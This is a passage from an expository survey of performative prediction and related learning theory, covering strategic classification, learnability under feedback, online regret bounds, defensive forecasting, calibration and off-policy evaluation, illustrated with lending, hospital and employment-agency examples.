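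The closer ρ is to 1, the more precise the required answer must be for the hardness result to apply. For a tolerance of 0.001 in the paper's measure of stability, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07. If ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough amount for the tolerance, a fast algorithm still exists. The result concerns worst-case responses, and real applicants may respond in simpler ways. But it rules out a fast, general remedy for strong feedback, unless computer scientists are wrong to believe that the hardest problems in PPAD have no fast algorithms.

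When the decision threshold is fixed, there may be no stable forecast. In the earlier hospital example, treatment cut deteriorations from 60% to 30%, so the refitted forecast fell below the 40% threshold and treatment stopped. The next refit returns the forecast to 60%, treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats. As in the election example, no single forecast comes true, although a hospital that may choose its forecast at random has more options. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is exactly 40%, which overstates the 30% risk under treatment just enough to trigger treatment.

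The jump at 40% causes the problem because it violates the assumption of a smooth response. A threshold does less harm if patients' forecasts are spread evenly, because a small change in the model then moves only a few patients across it. If many patients have identical files, they get the same forecast and all cross together.

### Applicants who know the rule

A distribution map describes how a population responds without explaining why. Strategic classification, introduced by Hardt and three colleagues in 2016, derives the response from people's incentives. Applicants know the rule and change their files if acceptance is worth more to them than the cost of the change. This is a special case of performative prediction in which applicants' choices determine the map. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is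 that performative prediction assumes a smooth response instead of modelling what people want.

Suppose credit scores are whole numbers, with equally many applicants at each score, and applicants repay if their true score is at least 600 and default otherwise. A loan is worth £200 to each applicant. Raising a score costs £10 a point and doesn't improve the ability to repay, so applicants will raise theirs by up to 20 points to get a loan. If the lender sets its cut-off at 600, everyone from 580 to 599 moves up to 600, gets a loan and defaults. In the new records, 20 of every 21 applicants with a score of 600 default, so the refitted cut-off is 601.

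The cut-off rises by one point at each refit and stops at 610. Of every 21 applicants who show exactly 610, 11 repay, so refusing them all would cause more errors than accepting them. The rule is then stable, but the lender still lends to everyone with a true score from 590 to 599. With a cut-off of 620, the lender would make no mistakes, because everyone with a true score from 600 to 619 would move up to 620 and nobody below 600 could.

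A lender that knows these costs can work out the 620 directly, without ten rounds of bad loans. This is the strongest argument for modelling the response. But the lender's accuracy depends on good applicants from 600 to 619 spending £105 each on average to prove they deserve a loan, and the lender's risk does not include that cost.

The calculation becomes much harder with many features. Hardt and his co-authors proved in 2016 that finding the optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists believe none exists. When a problem is this hard, engineers often improve a rule step by step until no small change helps. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding such a local optimum is hard for strategic classification, meaning that a fast method would also solve other local search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

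### Learning from records made before the response

These examples assume a known population. A real lender has n past cases, all from before it deployed the new rule. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask when such data are enough to find a rule with nearly the lowest performative risk. In their main model, the prediction changes the chance of default linearly. If p is an applicant's original chance, it becomes

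a₁p + a₂ after a prediction of default, and a₃p + a₄ after a prediction of repayment.

Suppose the lender charges a higher interest rate to people it predicts will default, and the higher rate pushes a tenth of those who would have repaid into default. Then a₁ is 0.9, a₂ is 0.1, a₃ is 1 and a₄ is 0. The only correction old records need is to count someone who repaid, but whom the new rule would have flagged, as 0.9 of an error instead of one. This is because the higher rate would have made a tenth of these people default. For the earlier scorecard that flags every missed payment, the correction lowers the estimated error rate from 8.0% to about 7.6%, but only because some people default when the lender charges them more.

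The corrected losses are still independent and bounded, so the usual proof works with slightly different constants. Kirev and colleagues conclude that every class of rules learnable in the ordinary PAC sense remains learnable under a known linear effect. They extend the result to some effects that also change applicants' features, provided the lender knows the effect and the effect multiplies the probability of any kind of case by at most a fixed factor.

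The guarantee weakens as knowledge of the effect becomes less exact. Suppose the lender knows only an interval for each of the four numbers, and the lengths of the intervals add up to ε. Then for any learning method, there is a situation in which, with probability at least one half, the chosen rule falls short of the best by at least ε/4. If ε is 0.2, that shortfall is at least 5 percentage points, and more old records cannot reduce it because they contain no information about the effect. If the effect can be anything, no method can learn. This is the earlier argument about two worlds with the same records, except that here the lender causes the shift.

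Kirev and colleagues tested the corrected method on real credit and income records, but they simulated the response. The method did better than ordinary fitting, and its advantage grew as the simulated effect got stronger. At the strongest settings its accuracy reached up to 100%, because the effect had made one outcome almost certain for everyone.

Another of their simulations shows a problem with retraining without a model of the response. If p is a person's original chance of default, a prediction of default lowered it to 0.8p, while a prediction of repayment raised it to 0.48p + 0.52. Repeated retraining alternated between two classifiers because, for anyone whose original chance was below 62.5%, a prediction of default made repayment more likely than not, and a prediction of repayment made default more likely than not. Each refit therefore reversed the previous prediction for these people.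 A lender that knows the formulas can avoid the cycle and minimise error by predicting default only for people whose original chance is above 37.5%.

### When the form of the response is unknown

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, do not assume that anyone knows the form of the effect. They require a strongly convex loss and a smooth response, in the sense that small changes in the model and the data lead to small changes in the next round of data. An institution fits a model to n people, its predictions change the data of at most m of them per round, and it refits. In their bound on how far the model falls short of the best one for the original population, the usual terms shrink as n grows. A further term is proportional to

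(m/n)^(1/r),

where r is the order of the Wasserstein distance, which is 2 in the paper's illustrations. A larger sample does not reduce this term if the same share of people reacts. If people react strongly enough to each new model, the term also grows exponentially with the number of refits.

The bounds become looser when the wider population reacts too. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicted, while everyone else does the opposite. Suppose a company tests a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco, who follow its advice and make its forecasts come true. Drivers in the rest of the Bay Area might then react in ways that make the forecasts wrong. Rodemann and colleagues recommend that, for the tightest guarantee, the company keep the model fitted before anyone reacted and use the reactions in the sample only to estimate how many people in the population will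 react.

They describe a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Their theorems establish this trade-off for guarantees, but not necessarily for the error itself, which need not rise when its upper limit does. Some changes make learning easier. For example, when a lender starts accepting people it used to refuse, it finds out whether they repay.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. Job centres in many countries predict who will stay unemployed for long and offer those people training, which may make the prediction false. The first illustration covers 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, 1,816 of them (3.0%) had at least one changed entry on file. From this, Rodemann and colleagues calculate that the model's average loss on the population exceeds its training loss by at most about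 0.3 nats, with 95% confidence. Nearly all of the 0.3 comes from the 3.0% whose data changed.

Predicting a 50% chance for every outcome gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so an allowance of 0.3 is large. If the training loss is above 0.39, the bound does not exclude a model worse than a coin flip. The 0.3 is also doubtful, because the calculation sets two unknown constants to 1 and assumes that the sensitivity of the response equals m/n. With the same inputs, the formula printed in the paper instead gives about 1 nat, which is too large to show that any model is better than a coin flip.

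The people and the changes in their files are real, but the records contain no predictions that a job centre acted on, so the 1,816 changes may have had nothing to do with predictions. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise "a mere illustration". In the second illustration, with 41,585 people, they simulated a job centre that gives training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and assumed that everyone who gets training finds work. With the paper's inputs, the bound's term for people's reactions is already 5.6 nats at 1%. No model in the class they considered can have a loss above about 5.3 nats, so the bound excludes nothing. The theory gives a reason to measure the share of people who react, but it does not yet give a job centre a usable guarantee.

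### How much the assumptions matter

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when people hardly respond to forecasts. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.505 − 0.01p, where p is the forecast, so forecasts can move the chance by only one percentage point. With squared loss, retraining settles almost at once near 0.5. With absolute loss, the best forecast is always 0 or 1, whichever outcome is more likely. A forecast of 0 makes the chance 50.5%, so the refitted forecast is 1. That makes the chance 49.5%, so the next forecast is 0 again. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a similar result for retraining by gradient steps, which can fail to converge when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, however weak the feedback.

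A lender can choose a strongly convex loss for a simple scorecard, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by letting the population depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This is more realistic, since applicants react to decisions and never see the weights. Rodemann and colleagues note that the approach needs stronger assumptions about how the population responds.

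The form of the response is harder to justify, because the lender cannot choose how people behave. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, defend using a simple formula for the response even if it is somewhat wrong. Their lender deploys a variety of randomly chosen models, fits the formula to the results, and then computes the best model as if the formula were true. The computed model's shortfall is at most twice the sum of two errors. The error from limited data shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but the error from using the wrong formula remains however much data the lender collects.

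In one example, a forecast θ between 0 and 1 changes the chance of heads to 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. If μ and η are both 0.1, the best-fitting b is 0.175. The forecaster then publishes 0.635, and the best forecast is 0.634, so the wrong formula does almost no harm. The risk is greater when part of the population behaves in a way the formula misses entirely. If 5% of applicants act unpredictably and losses lie between 0 and 1, the lender's shortfall can be as much as 10 percentage points, even with unlimited data.

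Methods that assume no formula avoid this error but need far more data. For one such method, Lin and Zrnic give a shortfall that shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, a shortfall of 0.1 with ten parameters would take on the order of 100 billion observations, compared with about 100 at the 1/√n rate. A lender therefore has little choice but to assume some formula and test it against applicants' actual responses. To fit the formula, it must first deploy scorecards that it expects to be worse than its current one, and some of the resulting harm falls on applicants whom those scorecards wrongly refuse.

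## The view that guarantees should assume nothing about the world

The guarantees so far all depend on some assumption about people that a lender can seldom check in advance. Online learning, another branch of learning theory, makes no such assumptions. It treats prediction as a game against an opponent who may choose any outcomes, even knowing the lender's method, and its guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes. They ensure only that the predictions will be nearly as good as some benchmark on the cases that actually occurred, so the predictions may still be poor.

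### Keeping up with the best of a hundred scorecards

Suppose a lender has N scorecards and doesn't know which will work well in the coming years. In each round, an applicant arrives and the lender follows one scorecard. The lender then learns every scorecard's loss on that applicant, which is between 0 and 1. The lender's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single scorecard on the same applicants.

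A lender that always uses the scorecard with the fewest errors so far can do very badly. If one scorecard predicts default for everyone and another predicts repayment for everyone, an opponent who can work out the lender's next choice can make that choice wrong every time. The lender then makes 10,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, while the better scorecard makes at most 5,000. To prevent this, the lender has to choose partly at random.

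The lender picks scorecards using a method called exponential weights. Every scorecard starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the lender picks a scorecard with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each scorecard's weight by exp(−η·ℓ), where ℓ is that scorecard's loss in the round and η is a small positive number.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N. In each round W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η·ℓ) under the lender's current odds. If the lender's expected loss in that round is m, Hoeffding's lemma, which also gave the bound for a single rule, caps the factor at exp(−ηm + η²/8). Let M be the lender's total expected loss after T rounds. Then

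W ≤ N·exp(−ηM + η²T/8).

W is also at least the weight of the best scorecard, which is exp(−ηL*) if its total loss is L*. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8·ln N/T) minimizes the right-hand side, giving √(T·ln N/2). With 100 scorecards and 10,000 applicants, η is about 0.061 and the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 per applicant. A scorecard that has made 50 more errors than the leader has about 5% of the leader's weight.

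Dividing the regret bound by T gives √(ln N/(2T)), the same expression Sterkenburg and Grünwald give for the average shortfall of a rule fitted to independent draws from one population. Dropping every assumption about the applicants therefore does not make the bound any larger, but the guarantee now covers applicants the lender has already judged instead of those it has yet to meet.

The best single scorecard is also a poor benchmark if a recession halfway through makes every fixed scorecard bad. The lender can use a stronger benchmark by treating each schedule of scorecards as a separate rule. With 100 scorecards and 10,000 rounds, there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ schedules with three changes. Because the bound depends on that number only through its logarithm, the regret against the best schedule is at most about 470, or 0.047 per applicant, though the best schedule may also be bad.

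### Forecasts that correct past errors

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed defensive forecasting in 2005. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe it as a kind of bookkeeping, in which the forecaster chooses each number to offset errors already made. Their simplest example is a forecaster who wants only the average forecast to match the frequency of an event. Let S be the total of outcomes minus forecasts so far. After a forecast p and an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the square of the new total is

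S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

If S is positive, a forecast of 1 keeps the middle term at or below zero whatever the outcome, and if S is negative, a forecast of 0 does the same. The square therefore grows by at most 1 per round, so after T rounds the average forecast is within 1/√T of the frequency.

If the forecaster starts with 0 and also forecasts 0 whenever S is zero, this method repeats the last outcome. Perdomo and Recht point out that the gap is then even smaller, at most 1/T. But a guarantee about the average is worth very little by itself, because every forecast can be wrong while the average is right. This happens if the event occurs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on.

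The remedy is to add more tests. A test is a function c(x, p) of the file and the forecast, and the forecaster passes it if the total of c(x, p)·(y − p) stays small. A test that equals 1 for everyone checks the overall average, and one that equals 1 only for recent arrivals checks that group. The forecaster keeps a running total for each test. Before each forecast, it multiplies each running total by that test's c(x, p) for the new applicant and adds the products to get S(p). If S(1) is zero or more, it forecasts 1. If S(0) is zero or less, it forecasts 0. Otherwise S(p) changes sign between 0 and 1, so if the tests are continuous in p, the forecaster can choose a p that makes S(p) zero. In all three cases (y − p)·S(p) cannot be positive. The sum of the squared running totals therefore grows in each round by at most the sum of the squared test values for that applicant.

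Suppose 10,000 applicants include 500 recent arrivals, and the forecaster runs both tests. The squares of the two totals add up to at most 10,500, so neither total can exceed about 102. The average forecast is within about 1 percentage point of the overall default rate, but for recent arrivals it could be off by 20 points.

Someone who acts on such forecasts as if they were true probabilities can also have low regret, provided the tests suit the loss. When the loss is squared error and the benchmark is the best constant forecast, the tutorial's bound on total regret is 2√(2T), or 0.028 per round over 10,000 rounds. Perdomo and Recht stress that low regret only guarantees forecasts about as good as this baseline, and that nothing can guarantee in advance that the baseline fits the data well.

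Adaptive conformal inference applies the same idea to prediction intervals. The earlier lender predicts how much of a £10,000 loan a borrower will repay, give or take a margin that starts at £1,200, and wants the range to contain the outcome 90% of the time. It adds £90 to the margin after each miss and subtracts £10 after each hit, so the total change is £100 for each miss minus £10 for each loan. The margin can never rise above £10,090, because a margin of £10,000 covers every possible outcome, or fall below −£10, because a negative margin always misses. After 10,000 loans the coverage must therefore be between 89.1% and 90.1%, whatever the borrowers do.

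This version does not require exchangeability, but useless ranges can satisfy it more easily. For example, a method achieves 90% coverage if it gives nine of every ten borrowers a range containing every possible outcome and gives the tenth an empty range.

### A forecast that defeats itself

Suppose an event happens exactly when its published forecast is below 50%. A forecast of 30% makes the event certain, while a forecast of 50% or 70% prevents it, so no single number can match the event's actual probability once it is published.

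A forecaster who refits to only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. One who forecasts the average of all past outcomes, starting from 0, publishes 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. These forecasts settle near one half, alternating between exactly one half and slightly less, and the event happens about half the time.

Randomising gives a similar result directly. Let the forecaster toss a coin each time and publish either 49% or 51%. The average forecast is 50%, and the event happens in half of the rounds. On any test, the expected error is

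½·c(0.49)·0.51 − ½·c(0.51)·0.51 = 0.255·[c(0.49) − c(0.51)].

For a test that changes gradually with the forecast, such as c(p) = p, this is about −0.005, and moving the two forecasts closer together brings it arbitrarily close to zero. A test that equals 1 below one half and 0 otherwise gives 0.255, and the figure stays above 0.25 however close the two forecasts are to one half. This test detects that the event happened every time the forecast was 49%. It matters in practice because anyone who takes precautions only when the forecast is at least 50% is unprepared exactly when the event occurs.

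Forecasters can pass such abrupt tests if outcomes do not react to the random part of the forecast. Perdomo and Recht give a method that computes a forecast, say 62%, and rounds it at random, publishing 60% with probability 0.6 or 65% with probability 0.4. The rounding makes an abrupt test behave like a gradual one on average, and the total error at each published value grows roughly as T^(2/3), more slowly than the number of rounds, T. In the self-defeating example, the event depends on the published number itself, so the rounding cannot help.

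*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests forecasting the outcome separately for each possible decision. In its example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast of the outbreak is correct, but a forecast of 100% without distancing and 0% with it is. This approach requires that the forecast affect the outbreak only through the government's decision, and that nothing else influence both the decision and the outbreak. These are assumptions about the world, though perhaps an epidemiologist could judge them.

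Even then, standard scoring rules can encourage false reports. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 100% without distancing and 30% with it, and the government picks whichever policy has the lower forecast. An honest forecast leads the government to choose distancing, and the expected squared error is 0.21 because the outcome is uncertain. A forecaster who instead reports 99% without distancing and 100% with it persuades the government to do nothing. The outbreak is then certain, and the squared error is only 0.0001. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules have this weakness in general, and propose other rules that avoid it under further conditions.

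### Calibrated forecasts of social events

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that correct public forecasts can exist when outcomes respond continuously to the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an efficient way to find calibrated forecasts without assuming continuity. A forecaster is performatively multicalibrated for a set of tests if the expected value of c(x, p)·(y − p) is close to zero for every test c in the set, where y is the outcome under the forecaster's own forecasts p.

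The theorem has several conditions. Forecasts may change outcomes but not people's features, which must be independent draws from one fixed population. Outcomes must lie in a known range. The chance of each outcome may depend on the person's features and the published forecast in any way whatever, including sudden jumps, but that dependence must stay the same throughout. The forecaster must be free to randomise. It runs an online method such as defensive forecasting on n people in turn, which yields n forecasting rules, and from then on picks one of those rules at random for each new person. With K bounded tests that are continuous in the forecast, the error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

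√(K/n) + 4√((ln K + ln(1/δ))/n).

With 100 tests and 95% confidence, this is 0.21 for 10,000 people and 0.021 for a million. Each test averages over the whole population, so an error of 0.021 could still mean a gap of 42 percentage points within a group that makes up 5% of the population.

Morgenstern's claim that accurate public forecasts are impossible is therefore false if accuracy means calibration in this sense. But the same paper proves that calibrated forecasts may have no predictive value. Suppose the chance of an event is p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes any given continuous test if the two numbers are close enough, although a steeper test chosen afterwards could still tell them apart. The average squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance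 of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. A forecaster who always publishes 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time and has an error of 0.01. As in the petrol example, where the stable forecast had the highest loss, a method that only matches its forecasts to outcomes may lead people to behave in the least predictable way.

### Mixtures of models that retraining leaves alone

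When people respond strongly or suddenly, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to find. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the institution draw a model at random from a mixture for each decision. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

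Their theorem holds for any distribution map. If a deterministic online method with bounded losses has a regret of at most G after deploying T models in turn, then an equal mixture of those models is stable to within G/T, on average over the samples. The proof compares the deployed models with any fixed model. In each round the learner commits to a model before it sees a case from the resulting population, so the difference in loss on that case is an unbiased estimate of the true difference. The estimation errors average out to zero, and the estimated differences add up to at most G. For forecasts between 0 and 1 with squared loss, refitting to all past data makes the mixture stable to within (1 + ln T)/T, or 0.056 after 100 forecasts. The same argument covers populations that react to the whole history of deployed models, and markets in which several institutions' models affect one another.

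This explains why ordinary retraining might not become unstable even when feedback is strong. The strong convexity and smooth responses that earlier proofs needed are no longer necessary. The drawback for an institution is that two applicants with identical files may get different decisions, depending on which model the lender drew at random.

Learning the mixture also takes many deployments. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, reaching a gap of ε can require deploying on the order of 1/ε² models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this to about d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. Their method keeps a region of candidate models, deploys one from the middle, and collects a large batch of cases. It uses the average gradient on that batch to find the direction in which the loss would fall, and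 discards the part of the region on the other side. When the remaining region is tiny, no rival can look clearly better than the deployed models on all the batches at once. The method then weights the deployed models so that no rival beats the mixture by more than ε.

For a scorecard with 20 parameters and a gap of 0.01, d·log(1/ε) is about 92 and 1/ε² is 10,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With 92 releases, a platform that releases three models a month could finish in about two and a half years. A lender that waits a year for the outcomes of each scorecard would need about 90 years. The method assumes that the distribution map stays fixed for that whole time. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is below about 1/d.

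The loss must still be convex. In one of the paper's examples, the population always copies the deployed model, and the loss is highest when data and model agree. For every possible mixture, some rival then does better by at least 0.25. The guarantee therefore does not extend automatically to neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex.

### What another policy would have caused

Regret compares the lender's choices with a fixed scorecard on the applicants who actually came, but different people might have applied if the lender had used that scorecard all along. Suppose a strict scorecard makes fewer errors than a lenient one on any given set of applicants, but its refusals drive reliable borrowers to other lenders for the next round. The table gives the average loss per round.

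| Scorecard used now | After a strict round | After a lenient round |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The strict scorecard is better by 0.05 in every round, whatever happened before. Exponential weights therefore moves almost entirely to the strict scorecard and loses about 0.35 per round. Its regret is close to zero, because the lenient scorecard would have lost 0.40 on the same applicants. If the lender had used the lenient scorecard from the start, it would have lost only 0.10 per round.

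The lender cares about policy regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had under the best fixed rule, including that rule's effects on who applies and how they behave. Here it is about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.25 per round.

No method can keep policy regret low in every world. In one possible world, using the strict scorecard in the first round permanently ruins the lender's reputation, so that it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, while starting with the lenient scorecard leads to no losses. In another world, the scorecards swap roles. The lender has no information about which world it is in when it makes its first decision, so in at least one of them it makes the ruinous choice with probability at least one half. Its expected policy regret there is at least half the number of remaining rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both scorecards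 do equally badly once its reputation is ruined.

The lender can do better if the effects of its decisions fade. In the table's example they last for one round, so the lender could use each scorecard in blocks of ten rounds, ignore the first round of each block, and find average losses of 0.35 and 0.10. But to design that trial, the lender must assume how long applicants' reactions last, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about the world.

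### Missing outcomes, slow outcomes and costly errors

Exponential weights requires every scorecard's loss on every applicant, but the lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. The lender could lend to a random tenth of applicants whatever the scorecards predict, learn only from those loans, and count each of them ten times. The estimated losses are then right on average but can be as large as 10, so the same proof gives a bound of about 1,517 instead of 152, excluding the cost of the extra bad loans.

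Delay does more damage to the guarantee. A lender that makes 200 loans a month and waits a year for outcomes has made 2,400 decisions before it learns anything. One simple way to handle the delay is to run 2,400 separate copies of the method, each judging every 2,400th applicant. Even if the lender could later see every outcome, the bound over 10,000 applicants would be about 7,430, or 0.74 per applicant. That guarantee is useless, because deciding by coin toss has an expected loss of only 0.5 per applicant.

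Even when outcomes arrive immediately, the errors a method makes while learning affect people. An advertising platform can show 152 extra unwanted adverts in 10,000 without much harm, and it may have another 10,000 users within a minute. A hospital choosing among 100 alarm rules for 500 patients has a regret bound of 34 extra errors, or nearly 7 per 100 patients. If those errors are missed cases of sepsis, a low average error rate among later patients does not help the patients whose sepsis was missed while the hospital was learning which rule to use.

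## The view that only a measured effect on outcomes justifies a policy

Most of the guarantees so far limit how often a rule's predictions are wrong. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm wants fewer patients to die, and even an accurate alarm won't achieve that if nurses ignore it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Lydia Liu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Angela Zhou and their co-authors argue that deploying a predictive model is an intervention, much like introducing a new drug or benefit, because it changes what staff do and so what happens to people. On this view, accuracy matters only insofar as it improves outcomes, and an institution has to show that people fare better with the model than under the procedure it replaces, such as a judge's discretion or a fixed list of priority groups.

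### Risk and benefit

Suppose an employment agency can offer training to people who have lost their jobs. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if the person would still be out of work a year later after taking the training, and 0 if not. Y(0) is defined the same way for a person who doesn't take the training. The agency only ever sees one of these outcomes for each person. A policy π turns a person's file x into a decision, and its value V(π) is the average of Y(π(x)), the outcome each person would have under π's decision. Lower values are better because Y counts people out of work.

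Training would lower one person's risk of long-term unemployment from 80% to 78% and another's from 50% to 30%. If an agency has one training place and gives it to the person at highest risk, it will train the first person and reduce risk by 2 percentage points instead of 20. The table shows the same choice with 100 people of each kind and 100 places.

| Who gets the places | Long-term unemployed among 200 | Policy value |
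|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 130 | 65% |
| Those at highest risk | 128 | 64% |
| Those who benefit most | 110 | 55% |

The risk estimates in this example are exactly right, so a more accurate risk model would not help. The agency needs estimates of the difference that training makes.

The people at highest risk are sometimes also the people an intervention would help most. This would be true of training if it halved everyone's risk. It was also true in the New York bail study, because jail makes it practically impossible to miss a court date, so ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also ranked them by how much detention would reduce that risk. But American courts use the same kind of score to decide who gets supervised release, which may involve an electronic tag or meetings with a counsellor, and supervision may not work best for the riskiest defendants.

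Studies of job training differ on whether it helps high-risk workers more. Dan Black and colleagues studied an American programme that required people who were predicted to spend a long time on benefits to attend training and other services, and found that the prediction was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin report from their earlier work on Swiss records that training tended to help high-risk workers more. Caseworkers had nevertheless been less likely to send those workers to the most effective courses. An agency therefore has to measure how the effect of its own programme varies with risk.

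The agency may also decide to put the worst-off first even if they gain less. In the example, that choice fits the agency's aims only if it values a one-point reduction in risk for the first person more than ten times as highly as the same reduction for the second. Some people may accept that weighting, but an agency that estimates only risk can't know what weighting its choice requires.

### Accurate models that do harm

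In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It fits a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and then treats only patients with good predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit more from it.

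The following numbers are invented. There are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with a slow-growing tumour. The AUC here measures how reliably the model ranks survivors above those who die.

| Patients treated | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors among 200 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 120 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only | 70% | 30% | 100 | 0.70 |
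| Fast-growing only | 70% | 50% | 120 | 0.60 |

The centre's new policy causes 20 more deaths, and the model's AUC rises because survival now differs more between the two kinds of patient. A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients of whom only 30% now survive. But if the centre refits the model, it will predict 30% survival for these patients. The model will then look accurate by both measures, and the centre will keep refusing treatment to the patients it could help.

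A policy can also improve outcomes while the model's AUC falls. Suppose a clinic that treated nobody starts giving a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The drug cuts their risk from 40% to 20%, while other patients' risk stays at 10%. With 100 patients in each group, there are 20 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If a regulator withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen, the high-risk patients would lose the treatment and there would be 20 more heart attacks.

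Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both on the old records and after launch has changed no outcomes. Either the patients got the same treatment as before, or treatment changed only for those on whom it has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration after launch. The theorems cover a model with one yes-or-no feature and a clinic that used to treat everyone or no one, so they do not show how often harmful cases arise in practice. In simulations, however, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually strong. Doctors also have real scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

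### A forecast for each action

A forecast fitted to old records reflects whatever treatment people used to get. In a study from Pittsburgh in the 1990s, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their risk was lower because the hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care. Zezulka and Genin point out that doctors who sent such patients home because of the forecast would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

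A forecast that comes true after publication can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it. If a forecast of 12.5% mortality leads doctors to admit half of them to intensive care, 12.5% will die and the forecast will be perfectly calibrated. Admitting all of them would have kept mortality at 5%.

Zezulka and Genin recommend giving doctors both numbers, 5% with intensive care and 20% without. They prefer this to policy learning, in which an algorithm outputs the decisions that best serve a chosen goal, because officials often disagree about the goal. If one side wants to train those who would benefit most and the other wants to train the neediest, neither can see from two lists of 100 names what it would lose by compromising. Both sides can get the facts they need from forecasts, such as 80% and 78% for one person and 50% and 30%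 for another.

As in the earlier outbreak example, such forecasts also remove the feedback problem if they affect the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both. Boeken and colleagues prove that the first condition is nearly necessary. If the forecast can affect the outcome in any way other than through the action, some world with the same causal structure has no correct forecast. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient will do well in hospital might become careless after admitting him. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually small if the person who sees the forecast does not also provide the treatment.

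When the conditions hold, retraining becomes simple. In the earlier hospital example, the single forecast alternated between 60% and 30% as treatment stopped and resumed. Separate forecasts of 60% without treatment and 30% with it are correct whatever the doctors do, so one refit finds them and later refits don't change them. This requires enough data, a suitable class of models, and both treated and untreated patients of each kind. The result doesn't cover people who change their files to suit the model, because they alter who appears in the data.

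Correcting the forecaster's incentives requires a separate change. When the chance of an outbreak was 100% without social distancing and 30% with it, the forecaster got a better score by lying. Suppose the government chooses the policy with the lower forecast chance of an outbreak nine times out of ten, and the other policy the rest of the time. Honest forecasts then have an average squared error of 0.19, and the false ones 0.07. If the government divides each error by the probability of the action it took, the averages become 0.21 and 0.70, so honest forecasts score better. However, this method requires the government to sometimes adopt the policy it believes to be worse.

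### Estimating a policy's value from old decisions

Dividing by probabilities also lets an institution estimate what a new policy would achieve before using it, which statisticians call off-policy evaluation. Let Dᵢ be the decision that person i received, and e(Dᵢ, xᵢ) the probability that the old procedure gave that decision to someone with file xᵢ. The inverse-propensity estimate of a policy's value is

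V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ 1[Dᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · Yᵢ / e(Dᵢ, xᵢ),

where the bracket is 1 if the old decision agrees with the new policy and 0 if it does not. Someone with a one-in-five chance of agreeing counts five times if they do, and so counts once on average. The estimate is therefore right on average.

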